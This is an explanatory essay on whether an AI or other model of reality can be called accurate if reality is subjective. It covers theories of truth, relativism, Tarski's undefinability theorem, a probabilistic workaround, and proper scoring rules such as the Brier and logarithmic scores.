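# Can an accurate model of reality be defined if reality is subjective? Truth, accuracy and AI systems

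## What does it mean to say that reality is subjective?

A model of reality is a representation of the world or part of it, such as a street map, a weather forecast or an engineer's equations for a bridge. Its accuracy is how well it fits what it represents. People who build and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems want this kind of accuracy, above all from large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and answer questions in ordinary language. According to Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, much of the optimism about these programs rests on the assumption that true statements never contradict one another and support one another by inference. If so, a language model could use what it has right to fill gaps and correct mistakes in what it learned.

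Critics reply that the demand for accuracy has no definite content, because reality is subjective. Fazal Ali, a newspaper columnist, argues in a similar spirit that an AI held to "truth" would have to settle philosophical disputes for everyone, which he considers impossible for an algorithm. The thought is much older than AI. The philosopher John Searle, in *Searle vs Lawson*, an exchange with the philosopher Hilary Lawson, describes it as a persistent confusion among intelligent undergraduates, whom he had taught for 60 years. They hold that all statements come from a perspective, that perspectives are subjective, and that each person therefore has a truth of his or her own. Applied to models, the reasoning runs as follows:

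1. A model is accurate if it matches reality.
2. Reality is subjective.
3. Where a matter is subjective, there is no single thing to match.
4. So the accuracy of a model of reality is undefined.

The conclusion follows only if "subjective" has the same meaning in steps 2 and 3. Each later question tests one of the steps. Three bear on step 1: whether a definition of accuracy presupposes a definition of truth, how to score a belief, and how one false model can be better than another. The main grounds for step 2 come from concepts, perception and physics. Step 3 looks strongest on matters of taste and value, and it also matters there how much agreement between observers is worth. The conclusion must be tested against what engineers do when they compare an AI system with the world or grade its answers.

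### A thermometer and a person who feels cold

Suppose a woman in an office says that it is cold, while the thermometer reads 21 °C. Whether her remark conflicts with the reading depends on what each is about.

A model's target is the part or aspect of the world that it represents, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains. The thermometer's target is the temperature of the air around it. The office heating system may contain a model whose target is the whole room. This model treats the room as one body of air at a single temperature, and so leaves out the draught by the window. Models normally leave things out. The same entry describes a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, which has the shape of the real car but not its material, and adds that no scale model is faithful in every respect. "Matches" in step 1 therefore has to mean something like "fits in the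 respects in question" rather than "copies", and somebody has to specify those respects.

Truth is a property of statements. "The air is at 21 °C" is true if the air is at 21 °C; what more there is to say about truth is in dispute. Accuracy, unlike truth, comes in degrees. If the air is at 21.3 °C, a reading of 21 is more accurate than a reading of 25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* compares accurate measurements, on the realist account, to arrows that land near the bull's eye, which represents the true value. It adds that most scientists and philosophers think the exact values of continuous quantities can't be known, so in practice people estimate accuracy by comparing one imperfect measurement with another. Paul Teller, in *Measurement Accuracy Realism*, challenges the assumption that exactly one number is the temperature of a glass of water. His challenge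 raises a serious worry about step 1, but it doesn't by itself show that temperature is subjective, just as a cloud's lack of an exact edge doesn't show that clouds are in the mind.

Evidence is whatever makes it more reasonable to believe a claim. The reading and the woman's feeling are both evidence about the air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015) gives a similar example, in which seeing something yellow in a supermarket makes it reasonable to believe that a lemon is there. The woman's feeling is weaker evidence than the reading because tiredness or a thin shirt could produce the same feeling without any change in the air temperature.

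Her remark can mean two things. If she means that the air is at a low temperature, her remark and the thermometer reading have the same target, and she may well be wrong. If she is reporting how she feels, the target is her own state, and a reading of 21 °C does not refute her. The remark and the reading can then both be accurate without there being two realities.

A sceptic might answer that the thermometer is only one more human perspective, and its history gives this some support. People first ordered things from hot to cold by crude and ambiguous methods. The philosopher Hasok Chang, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, describes how thermometers grew out of that practice and then repeatedly corrected it. Nobody began without assumptions. But this is the history of the concept of temperature and the practice of measuring it. It does not follow that the air in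 the office had no temperature until somebody invented the scale.

### Five claims under one word

"Reality is subjective" can express at least five different claims, and each is plausible about something.

- Some things exist only in minds. A pain exists only while somebody feels it.
- Some answers depend on opinion. Whether liquorice is tasty turns on what the person eating it thinks of it.
- Some facts hold only relative to a viewpoint. The lamp is on the left for the woman at the desk and on the right for the colleague who sits facing her.
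- What counts as an object depends on concepts. On the table lies one pack of cards, or fifty-two cards.
- People know the world only through perception. To find out whether it is raining, somebody has to look, listen or put out a hand.

Searle distinguishes existing only in a mind from depending on opinion. Pains, tickles and itches are "ontologically subjective" because they exist only when a subject experiences them. The claim that Rembrandt was the greatest painter who ever lived is "epistemically subjective" because it is a matter of opinion, whereas people can settle as a matter of fact whether he was born in 1606. According to Searle, the students confuse the two senses. Every statement comes from a conscious subject whose point of view exists only in experience, but the statement need not be about an experience, and its truth need not be a matter of opinion. The woman who says "the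 air is at 15 °C" speaks from her own point of view, but her statement is about the air, and it is false.

Left and right support the objection even less, because facts of this kind are relative to an observer but the observer doesn't decide them. Once the viewpoint is specified, whether the lamp is on the left or the right has one answer, and a camera on the woman's chair would record the lamp on the same side as she sees it.

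The dependence of reality on concepts is a harder case. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that it is senseless to ask what the world contains independently of how people conceive of it, because which objects exist depends on the conceptual scheme, the set of concepts people use to sort them. The pack of cards is a mild example, since anyone who decides to count cards will get fifty-two whatever answer they prefer, but other examples may be less mild.

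The objection also needs all of reality to be subjective, and the everyday examples show only that some of it is. Democritus, an ancient source of the idea, made this distinction himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* quotes a saying in which he assigned sweet, bitter, hot, cold and colour to convention, then added that in reality there are atoms and void. He therefore treated cold, such as the woman's, as a matter of convention without treating everything that way.

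### Knowing the world only through perception

People who extend subjectivity from some things to everything most often rely on the claim about perception. It is a different kind of claim from the other four because it concerns how people find out about the world, not what the world is like or what determines the answer to a question about it.

In 1985 the Australian philosopher David Stove ran a competition to find the worst argument in the world, with half the marks for badness and half for popularity among philosophers, and awarded himself the prize. *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World* (Franklin, 2002) describes his winning entry, which argues that because people know things only from their own position and through their own senses and concepts, they cannot know things as they are in themselves. Stove parodied this by arguing that we can eat oysters only under the physiological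 conditions of being eaten, and therefore cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves. Alan Olding's version was "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see." The premise of the original argument is close to a truism, but the much stronger conclusion does not follow without the further claim that our forms of perception hide or distort what they present, which is the point in dispute.

Franklin compares the brain to a calculator. When somebody types in 2 + 2, the wiring explains why a 4 appears, but a full explanation also has to mention arithmetic, because the designers laid out the wiring to follow it. Similarly, a causal story about how a belief came about does not by itself count against the belief. This will not satisfy a determined sceptic, who wants to know why anyone should think that brains resemble working calculators and not broken ones. Franklin accepts that there may be a real problem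 about how to get from what is inside the head to the world outside it, and he does not apply Stove's verdict to the old sceptical argument that no mark distinguishes true experiences from false ones.

If the sceptic is right, nobody can tell whether a model is accurate, but that is a different conclusion from step 4. If a jar of coins lies at the bottom of the sea and no one will ever recover it, a guess that it holds 200 coins is still either close to the actual number or far from it. Getting from "nobody could find out" to "there is nothing to be right about" requires a further thesis, and a few philosophers have argued for one. The most important of them, Michael Dummett, held that people's understanding of a sentence must show in how they use it, and that their use responds only to evidence they can detect. On his view, there is no good reason to suppose that speakers grasp what would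 make "Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock" true if nobody could ever check. This is a serious argument, but it depends on claims about meaning, which the fact that people perceive the world through their senses does not establish.

### Realism, anti-realism and a cup of espresso

Dummett's position is a form of anti-realism. Realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) defines it, is the view that the world is as it is independently of how humans or other inquirers take it to be. Anti-realists doubt or deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism* divides the realist's view into a claim about existence and a claim about independence. For example, a realist about the moon holds that it exists and is spherical, and that this is independent of anything anyone says or thinks. Realists accept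 ordinary kinds of dependence, such as a square table's dependence on the carpenter who made it. People can also be realists about some subjects and not others, and many philosophers are realists about rocks but not about beauty. J. T. M. Miller's *Metaphysical Realism and Anti-Realism* lists accessibility as a further core commitment, separate from existence and independence, so someone can doubt that we have access to the world without doubting that it is independent of us.

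Philosophers often shorten the independence claim to "mind-independence", but Colin McGinn points out in *The Meaning of Realism* that this term cannot express realism about the mind, since the mind is hardly independent of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of savouring espresso. The experience depends on a mind, and what it is like depends partly on the drinker's beliefs and expectations. Yet the experience does occur, and if our descendants all came to dismiss conscious experiences as illusions, they would be mistaken. So a thing can depend on a mind for its existence without depending on anyone's opinion about whether it exists, and realists care about dependence on opinion.

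The example seriously weakens step 3. The woman's feeling of cold exists only in her mind, but a colleague who says she is pretending is still either right or wrong. A model of how she feels therefore has a single fact to match.

Dependence on opinion gives the objector a more promising argument, and the British philosopher Crispin Wright found a way to explain what such dependence means. If judges in ideal conditions always have opinions on some subject that agree with the facts, either their opinions track facts that were already there or their opinions determine what the facts are. Tracking is the natural account of judgments about air temperature, but the second account is at least a possible one for judgments about what is funny. Wright also proposed a test, on which facts look much less independent of people's beliefs if they explain things only by way of those beliefs. The Stanford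 Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the test with a frozen pond. The ice explains why people believe that the pond has frozen, but it also explains why the goldfish cluster at the bottom, why somebody slips, and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero.

Even where opinion fixes the facts, a description of them may still be accurate. Gideon Rosen imagines an anthropologist who can reliably predict which jokes a group will judge funny; for her, what the group would think is as solid a fact as any other. The encyclopedia entry expresses doubt that this rescues realism: if the gases on Jupiter's moons turned out to depend directly on our minds, it would be little comfort to learn that facts about minds are objective. That doubt seems fair, but the objector's conclusion was about accuracy, and the anthropologist's predictions can be accurate or inaccurate whichever side is right about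 realism. Her case doesn't settle which group's opinion should count when groups differ.

In *Searle vs Lawson*, Lawson agrees that the students' relativism refutes itself, since "there is no truth" would have to be true, but he rejects Searle's distinction because it already assumes that objectivity is possible. Even "Rembrandt was born in 1606", he argues, depends on a choice among Chinese, Gregorian, Julian, Islamic and other calendars, and the calendars depend on ways of "holding" the world that could have been otherwise. This is a weak argument for subjectivity. Different calendars attach different numbers to the same birth, and a person can convert between them, just as 21 °C and about 70 °F are the same temperature.

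His stronger complaint, following Putnam, is that a century of analytic philosophy has produced no credible theory of how language connects to the world. If so, the obscure word in the numbered argument is "matches" in step 1, rather than "subjective" in step 2. In a later essay, *Reality, Closure and the illusion of truth*, Lawson accepts that reality constrains how minds divide it up but denies that the resulting divisions describe it. He calls them tools for acting within it. He can therefore say that a thermometer that reads 21 °C in a freezing office is a bad tool. The realist will say it is a bad tool because the air is not at 21 °C. He and the realist then disagree about whether that explanation needs a theory of truth.

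## Must truth be defined before accuracy can be?

A heating engineer can describe how accurate the office system's model is without using the word "true". If the model puts the room at 21 °C and the room is at 19 °C, the error is the difference between them, two degrees. A smaller error means a more accurate model.

This definition assumes that the number stands for the temperature of the room and not, for example, the number of people in it. Lawson's complaint that nobody has explained how language connects to the world therefore applies to the model too. Someone who thinks truth must be defined first will say that only a theory of truth can explain this connection. Philosophers have proposed five main kinds of theory, which give different accounts of what the engineer means.

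### Correspondence

According to the correspondence theory, a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact. In the standard modern version, a fact is a thing in the world made up of objects and properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) gives the example of the belief that the singer Samuel Ramey sings. This belief is true because the world contains a fact made up of Ramey and singing, and the structure of that fact mirrors the structure of the belief. The belief that he dances is false if the world contains no fact made up of Ramey and dancing.

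A model usually has many parts, so it can correspond to its target in some places and not in others. Suppose the heating model has one number for the radiator's temperature, another for the air's, and an equation that links them. It is accurate to the extent that the numbers match the actual temperatures and the equation matches how the radiator warms the air.

Supporters of the correspondence theory mostly argue that it is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* quotes Descartes, who said truth seemed so clear a notion that nobody could be ignorant of it. It also quotes William James, who held a rival theory but granted that any dictionary defines truth as agreement with reality. In a 2009 survey of staff at 99 leading philosophy departments, 50.8% accepted or leaned towards correspondence. But obviousness is a weak argument, because James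 and others accept the dictionary definition and disagree about what "agreement" means.

The main difficulty for the correspondence theory is saying what facts are. In *Truth, correspondence theory of*, Rasmussen (2018) points out that it is true that there are no hobbits, yet it is unclear what real thing this truth could correspond to. Some correspondence theorists answer that the world contains negative facts. They then face pressure to add "either-or" and "if-then" facts, until every true sentence has a fact with the same structure. The American philosopher W. V. Quine concluded that philosophers had projected facts from sentences to give the sentences something to correspond to. If he was right, correspondence to facts cannot explain why a sentence is true.

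### Coherence

Coherence theorists hold that a belief is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* explains that consistency isn't enough for coherence, because two contradictory claims can each be consistent with the same system. Coherence has to be something stronger, such as mutual explanatory support. Coherence theorists disagree about whose beliefs count. Candidates include the largest consistent set that people now hold, the set they would hold at some limit of inquiry, and the beliefs of an all-knowing being.

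On this view, the heating model's figure of 19 °C would be accurate if it fitted the thermometer readings, the boiler records and the rest of what people believe about heat. Engineers do check models this way. Some early coherence theorists also thought that truth comes in degrees. Harold Joachim, a British idealist, held that only the complete system of truth was wholly true, and that any single judgment was true to some degree.

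The best-known argument for the theory is that people can't compare their beliefs directly with the facts, only with other beliefs. When the engineer checks the model against the thermometer, she compares it with what she believes the thermometer reads. But truth could still be correspondence even if, as with the jar of coins at the bottom of the sea, nobody could find out whether the model corresponds to the room. Coherence theorists therefore add a claim about meaning, much like Dummett's, that a sentence can be made true only by a condition speakers can recognise when they assert it. They hold that coherence with the speakers' other beliefs is the only such condition.

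Bertrand Russell objected that "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with some set of propositions. Coherence theorists reply that nobody believes that set. Ralph Walker then asked what makes it true that people believe one set rather than another. If the answer is an objective fact about people, truth here seems to consist in something besides coherence. If the answer is coherence again, the set in which Austen was hanged can include the proposition that everybody believes it. Coherence theorists can say that there is an objective fact about what people believe, but that the truth of any statement about that fact still consists in coherence. This is consistent, but it makes restricting truth to coherence look rather arbitrary.

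If truth were coherence with people's actual beliefs, a model that matched a shared mistake would be accurate. For example, if every thermometer in a city read three degrees high and nobody ever had reason to suspect it, a heating model that agreed with the thermometers would be accurate. A coherence theorist can avoid this result by defining truth as coherence with the beliefs people would hold at the limit of inquiry, provided that inquiry would eventually have exposed the fault.

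### What works, and what would survive inquiry

Pragmatists start by asking what practical difference it makes to call a belief "true". Charles Sanders Peirce, who founded the school, held that the truth is the opinion investigators would ultimately agree on if they pursued a question far enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), James maintained that "it is useful because it is true" and "it is true because it is useful" mean exactly the same thing. For James, an accurate heating model is one that people can rely on to keep the room comfortable, while for Peirce it is one whose predictions would stand up to any further test.

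Pragmatists argue that defining truth as correspondence to reality neither helps people find truths nor explains why they should want them. Peirce thought the definition was correct only as a nominal one. John Dewey, the third classical pragmatist, kept the word "correspondence" but compared it to the way a key fits a lock, which a person can check by turning the key.

James's version has an obvious problem, since some truths are useless and some falsehoods are useful. A thermostat that reads two degrees high might save fuel without anyone noticing, but its reading would still be wrong. James added that he meant usefulness in the long run and on the whole, but he did not say how long. Dewey's version has a different problem, because he reserved "true" for the results of inquiry, so a claim is neither true nor false until somebody tests it. That fits badly with forecasts. If two people predict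 tonight's low temperature and nobody ever checks their predictions, one of them may still have been closer.

Peirce's version avoids both problems, but it has trouble with questions that no inquiry would settle. Jane Austen presumably wrote some definite number of sentences on 17 November 1807, though research may never reveal it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against coherence theories. Defenders of those theories reply that the example assumes a claim can be true when nobody could ever have grounds for it, which they deny, and a Peircean could give the same reply.

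### "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white

In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski took a different approach. He asked what any adequate definition of truth for a given language would have to imply, and his answer was every sentence of this form:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

When we say that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, the words in quotation marks name a sentence, and the same words without quotation marks are about snow. The statement looks trivial because the words are repeated, but the difference is easier to see across two languages: "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

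Tarski also showed how to build a definition that passes this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his method with a tiny language that has two basic sentences and the words "or" and "not". It needs four rules:

- "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.
- "Grass is green" is true if and only if grass is green.
- A sentence of the form "A or B" is true if and only if A is true or B is true.
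- A sentence of the form "not A" is true if and only if A is not true.

The four rules cover every sentence in the language, even though there are infinitely many, since "or" and "not" can be added repeatedly. Tarski also split the basic sentences into names and predicates. "Snow" refers to snow, a thing satisfies "is white" if it is white, and "snow is white" is true if what "snow" refers to satisfies "is white". Correspondence theorists can therefore explain truth through links between words and things, without needing a sentence-like fact for each truth.

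Hartry Field argued in 1972 that the links between words and things still need an explanation. Saying that "snow" refers to snow doesn't explain why that word refers to that stuff. Field hoped for a physical explanation, perhaps in terms of causes. In the heating model, the link is easy to explain. A sensor on the wall makes the number rise when the air warms up, and the designers chose the number to track the temperature. But this explanation isn't a general theory of reference, and it depends on what the designers had in mind.

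Deflationists think that Tarski's schema is all anybody needs to say about truth. In their view, traditional theories mistakenly assume that truth has a nature to discover (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deflationism, 2021). They hold that calling "snow is white" true adds nothing to saying that snow is white. The word "true" is useful because it lets people endorse claims they can't list or haven't heard. For example, someone can say "the next thing Bill says will be true" without knowing what Bill will say.

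Accuracy then becomes rather simple. "The model is always right about the temperature" is short for an endless list of statements: if the model gives 19 °C, the room is at 19 °C; if it gives 20 °C, the room is at 20 °C; and so on. The engineer still measures degrees of accuracy by subtracting one temperature from the other.

Critics object that truth seems to explain things, such as why people with true beliefs about the bus timetable catch more buses. A deflationist can answer that Ann caught her bus because she believed it left at nine and it did leave at nine, which involves no special property. A more troublesome objection is about meaning. Many philosophers think that to understand a sentence is to know what would make it true. If so, deflationists would be going in a circle if they explained truth using sentences that people already understand. Field, who later became a deflationist,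 accepted that the view needs an account of meaning that doesn't rely on truth. So on a deflationary view, Lawson's question about how words or numbers come to be about the world remains unanswered, but it becomes a question about meaning and representation, which an account of truth need not settle.

### More than one kind of truth

Crispin Wright and Michael Lynch have proposed that statements can be true in different ways. A claim about a radiator might be true because it corresponds to the radiator, while a moral claim might be true because people would be warranted in asserting it. This pluralism is appealing because it accommodates both the intuition that there is something in the world for "the radiator is hot" to match and the doubt that reality contains moral facts in the same sense. A pluralist can accept the engineer's account of accuracy for temperatures and use a different one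 for values.

Pluralists about truth assign different truth properties to different subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats arguments that mix subjects as a difficulty for them. Suppose a firm knowingly sold unsafe heaters. Anyone who knowingly sells unsafe heaters acts wrongly, so the firm acted wrongly. The argument is valid, so if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true too. But one premise is factual and the other moral, and it is unclear which kind of truth the argument preserves. Lynch answers that truth is a single role that different properties can fill, so the argument preserves whatever fills the role. Pluralists also have to say where one domain ends and the next begins, since "This heater is dangerous" could be a factual claim or a moral one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* includes the problem of separating domains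 in its list of objections.

### Realism without a theory of truth

In *Realism and Truth* (1984), the Australian philosopher Michael Devitt insisted that realism is a claim about the world and should be kept apart from any claim about truth or meaning. "There were mountains before there were people, and they would have been there whatever anyone thought" is not a claim about sentences, so a person can assert it and be a deflationist about truth, or have no view about truth at all. Kirkham (1998) notes in *The common essence of correspondence theories* that a person can also believe both that truth is correspondence to facts and that the facts depend on minds, as the British idealist J. M. E. McTaggart did. So even someone who says that reality is subjective could accept that an accurate model is one that corresponds to it.

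Anti-realists in Dummett's tradition can reply that they accept the schema too, so nobody can refute them with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a claim that there is uranium in some region of the universe too distant for anyone ever to inspect. Realists and anti-realists agree that "there is uranium there" is true if and only if there is uranium there. But a realist holds that the claim is either true or false. An anti-realist who identifies truth with what people could in principle verify sees no reason to hold that it is either, and will understand "there is uranium there" in the same restricted way. Devitt's sentence about mountains doesn't settle how far its truth can extend beyond possible evidence.

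This matters for accuracy only when nobody can check the model. Suppose a model of the universe puts uranium in the distant region. The realist thinks the model is right or wrong about that, and the anti-realist doesn't. Both can say the heating model is two degrees out, because somebody can check.

### The map and the territory

The same dispute has run for years on LessWrong, an online forum for self-described rationalists, who often compare beliefs to a map and reality to the territory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends the comparison in *The Useful Idea of Truth*. He begins with a psychological test in which a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. Children under four say Sally will look for it in the box. Older children say she will look in the basket, because they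 have learned to keep track of both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is.

Yudkowsky concedes that anyone who judges Sally's belief is comparing it with a belief of their own. But his beliefs determine what he predicts, while reality determines what happens when he tests the prediction. Someone who steps off a cliff because he is certain he can fly will still fall.

Yudkowsky then asks why anyone needs the word "true" in addition to words for the belief and the sky. He imagines an AI that works alone and never argues with anyone. It can believe that it is daytime, look out of a window, see darkness and change its mind without a concept of truth. It would need the concept to state general lessons, for example that people must look at a city to draw an accurate map of it, or that hypotheses that predict successfully deserve more confidence. This is close to the deflationist's point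 about generalisation, although Yudkowsky presents it as a defence of correspondence.

In *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, G Gordon Worley objects that correspondence assumes a territory before anyone can find out whether one exists. He would drop that assumption and call a belief true to the extent that it predicts experience. A commenter replied with the Game of Life, a simulated universe in which each square of a grid is on or off. A list of every square's state at every step would describe that universe completely. Creatures inside it could never write the description down, but they could reason about it and know some of its rules. Worley answered that such a description is only an inference from inside the universe, and that people who build on it risk serious error. The commenter fairly pointed out that uncertainty about a thing doesn't make the idea of it nonsense.

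Worley's proposal still allows for accuracy, since predictions can fail. But it has trouble accommodating Yudkowsky's example of a photon that has travelled so far into an expanding universe that it can never again affect anyone on Earth. No future experience depends on whether the photon still exists, but it would be strange to suppose that photons vanish once nobody can detect them.

*Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth*, another post on the forum, argues for pragmatism on the grounds that people only ever compare models with other models. Somebody who says that a portrait has the scar on the wrong cheek is comparing the drawing with a visual model that their brain has produced. A causal link to the world doesn't establish correspondence, the writer argues, because Ptolemy's mistaken beliefs about the Sun's motion were also causally linked to the Sun. The remaining test is whether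 a model helps people achieve their goals. Newton's mechanics may be the better model for designing cannons, and relativity for designing satellite navigation.

One commenter noticed that the argument undermines its own conclusion. If people have access to the world only through models, they can judge whether they achieved their goals only through models too. The cannon designer has to look where the ball landed. If looking is enough to establish success, it should also be enough to establish that the ball landed where the model predicted.

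### What Tarski proved impossible

Tarski is also famous for a proof, inspired by the liar paradox, that seems to threaten any definition of truth. If "this sentence is not true" is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true. Tarski's proof doesn't use the word "this", so it can't be dismissed as a trick with that word. It concerns a formal language that can express basic arithmetic, and it runs as follows.

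1. Give every sentence and formula in the language a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Statements about numbers can then also serve as statements about sentences.
2. Suppose that the language contains a formula True(n) that holds for the code numbers of all its true sentences and no others. Then for every sentence A, True(code of A) holds if and only if A.
3. Some formulas have a gap for a number, such as "n is even". Let d(n) be the code of the sentence that results from taking formula number n and putting the number n itself in the gap. This is a mechanical operation, and arithmetic can express it.
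4. The formula "not True(d(n))" has a code number too. Call it k. Put k in the gap to get the sentence "not True(d(k))", and call this sentence G.
5. By the definition in step 3, d(k) is the code of the sentence that results from putting k in the gap of formula k. That sentence is G. So G holds if and only if not True(code of G).
6. By step 2, True(code of G) holds if and only if G does. Together with step 5, this means that True(code of G) holds if and only if it doesn't, which is a contradiction. The language therefore contains no such formula.

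By the theorem, a language with this much arithmetic cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. A richer language can define truth for those sentences, but not for all of its own. Within arithmetic, logicians can still define truth for all sentences up to any fixed level of complexity.

The paradox doesn't affect weather forecasts. To define accuracy for "it will rain in Leeds on Tuesday", a forecaster needs to talk about rain in Leeds, and none of her forecasts is about its own truth. English as a whole is harder to deal with because its speakers apply "true" to English sentences of every kind, and the paradox shows that they can't accept every instance of the schema without giving up something in ordinary logic. This is a problem for theories of truth.

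### A language with its own probabilities

The theorem matters to anyone who wants to build a system that can reason about all of its beliefs, including its beliefs about those beliefs. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a partial way round it, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes as a loophole. The usual ways round the theorem are to move to a richer language or to let some sentences be neither true nor false. Christiano and his colleagues found the second unsatisfying, because such a language cannot express which sentences lack a truth value, and many harmless statements about the language can end up without one.

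"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" proves that a language can contain a symbol P for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to its sentences, even though it can't contain its own truth predicate. P must meet a condition of self-knowledge: if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner must be certain that it does.

A probabilistic version of the liar paradox shows how the contradiction disappears. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than one half".

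- If the reasoner gave G a probability above one half, it would be certain of that, and so certain that G is false. It would then have to give G a probability of 0.
- If it gave G a probability below one half, it would be certain of that, and so certain that G is true. It would then have to give G a probability of 1.
- Exactly one half is consistent. The reasoner is certain that the probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and within any narrower range around one half, but it isn't certain on which side of one half it falls.

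The reasoner can therefore know its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect. The authors suggest that this imprecision matters very little, since in practice people treat most meaningful claims as probable to some degree. Their proof shows that a suitable P exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. The result is also about self-knowledge, so a reasoner could satisfy the condition and still give a 90% probability to rain on a day that turns out dry. Accuracy about the weather needs a separate measure, such as a rule for scoring probabilities.

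### True for me

When Searle's students said that everyone has their own truth, they meant something closer to the view of Protagoras than to any of the five theories. Protagoras, a Greek thinker of the fifth century BC, held that man is the measure of all things. In Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*, Socrates takes this to mean that whatever a person believes is true for that person. This claim covers every subject, so it goes well beyond the view that truth is relative only in matters of taste.

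Socrates argues that the doctrine defeats itself. Most people believe that Protagoras is wrong, and according to his doctrine what they believe is true, so he has to admit that the doctrine is false. Many readers have noticed that this argument leaves out a qualification. Protagoras has to admit only that his doctrine is false for the people who reject it, and it can still be true for him.

Myles Burnyeat, a British historian of philosophy, defended Plato's argument against Protagoras in 1976. Protagoras claims that each person's beliefs are true for that person. In Burnyeat's view, anyone who asserts this to others presents it as simply true, and adding "for me" doesn't undo the assertion. A relativist may answer that he is only reporting how things look to him and inviting others to see them the same way. He can do that, but it gives people who see things differently no reason to agree.

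Steven Hales offered a better reply in 1997, in *A Consistent Relativism*. He granted that "everything is relative" refutes itself if it means that every claim is true from some perspectives and untrue from others. If that claim holds from all perspectives, it is an exception to itself, and if it fails from some, then from those perspectives something is not relative. Hales recommended the weaker claim that whatever is true is true relative to some perspective, which can hold from every perspective without contradiction.

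With this reply, relativism survives Plato's objection but becomes much less useful to someone who thinks that accuracy is undefined. The weaker claim allows a statement to be true from every perspective, and "the room is at 19 °C" might be one. To show that it isn't, a relativist would need an argument about temperature specifically.

Plato had another, less famous argument that bears more directly on models. A man with no medical training thinks that he will have a fever tomorrow, and his doctor thinks that he won't. Socrates asks whether both will be right, so that the man will be feverish for himself but not for the doctor. The mathematician Theodorus agrees that this would be absurd. Even if how hot the man feels is true only for him, he will either feel hot tomorrow or not, so his forecast can be wrong.

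## Can a belief be scored without knowing what reality ultimately is?

Plato's patient and his doctor each made a yes-or-no forecast about the fever. Most forecasters are less sure. If one doctor gives a fever a 20% chance, another gives it 70%, and the fever comes, the second doctor made the better forecast, though the first wasn't simply wrong. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence, and write it as a number from 0 (certain that it won't happen) to 1 (certain that it will).

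To score a credence, a person needs to know only two things: the number, and whether the event happened. The most widely used rule comes from the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950. If a forecaster states a probability q, the Brier penalty is:

- (1 − q)² if the event happens
- q² if it doesn't.

Suppose it rains in Leeds on Tuesday. A forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.8 gets a penalty of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and one who gave it 0.6 gets (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If the day had stayed dry, the penalties would have been 0.64 and 0.36, and the more cautious forecaster would have scored better.

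The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. On the wet Tuesday this gives 0.22 for the forecast of 0.8 and 0.51 for the forecast of 0.6. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. A Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches 0.

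### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Some plausible scoring rules would reward people for misreporting what they believe. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of a penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 if she states 0.6, but 0.47 if she states 0.65. If she claims to be certain of rain, her expected penalty falls to 0.40.

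The Brier score doesn't have this problem. If her credence is p and she states q, she expects a penalty of (1 − q)² with probability p and of q² with probability 1 − p:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change p(1 − p) by stating a different number, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so she expects the lowest penalty when she states what she believes. With a credence of 0.6, she expects a penalty of 0.24 if she says 0.6 and 0.2425 if she says 0.65. A scoring rule is called proper if people expect to do best under it by stating what they believe. The logarithmic score is also proper.

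The proof assumes that the forecaster wants the lowest expected penalty. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who wants to win a contest has different incentives. If a contest is set before a close election and many of its questions depend on who wins, a forecaster who treats one result as certain will do very well half the time and terribly the other half. This gives her a better chance of first place than an honest forecaster has. The winner of a 2022 contest said he had done something like this on purpose.

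### Worse whatever happens

A belief usually can't be scored until the outcome is known. But some sets of credences score worse than an alternative whatever the outcome, and a person can know this in advance.

If Maria has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also a credence of 0.6 that it won't, her two Brier penalties will be 0.16 and 0.36 whether or not it rains, for a total of 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, her total would be 0.50 in either case. Her credences are therefore less accurate than these in every possible case, which philosophers call being accuracy-dominated. The same is true under the logarithmic score, where her total penalty is 1.43 and the alternative's is 1.39.

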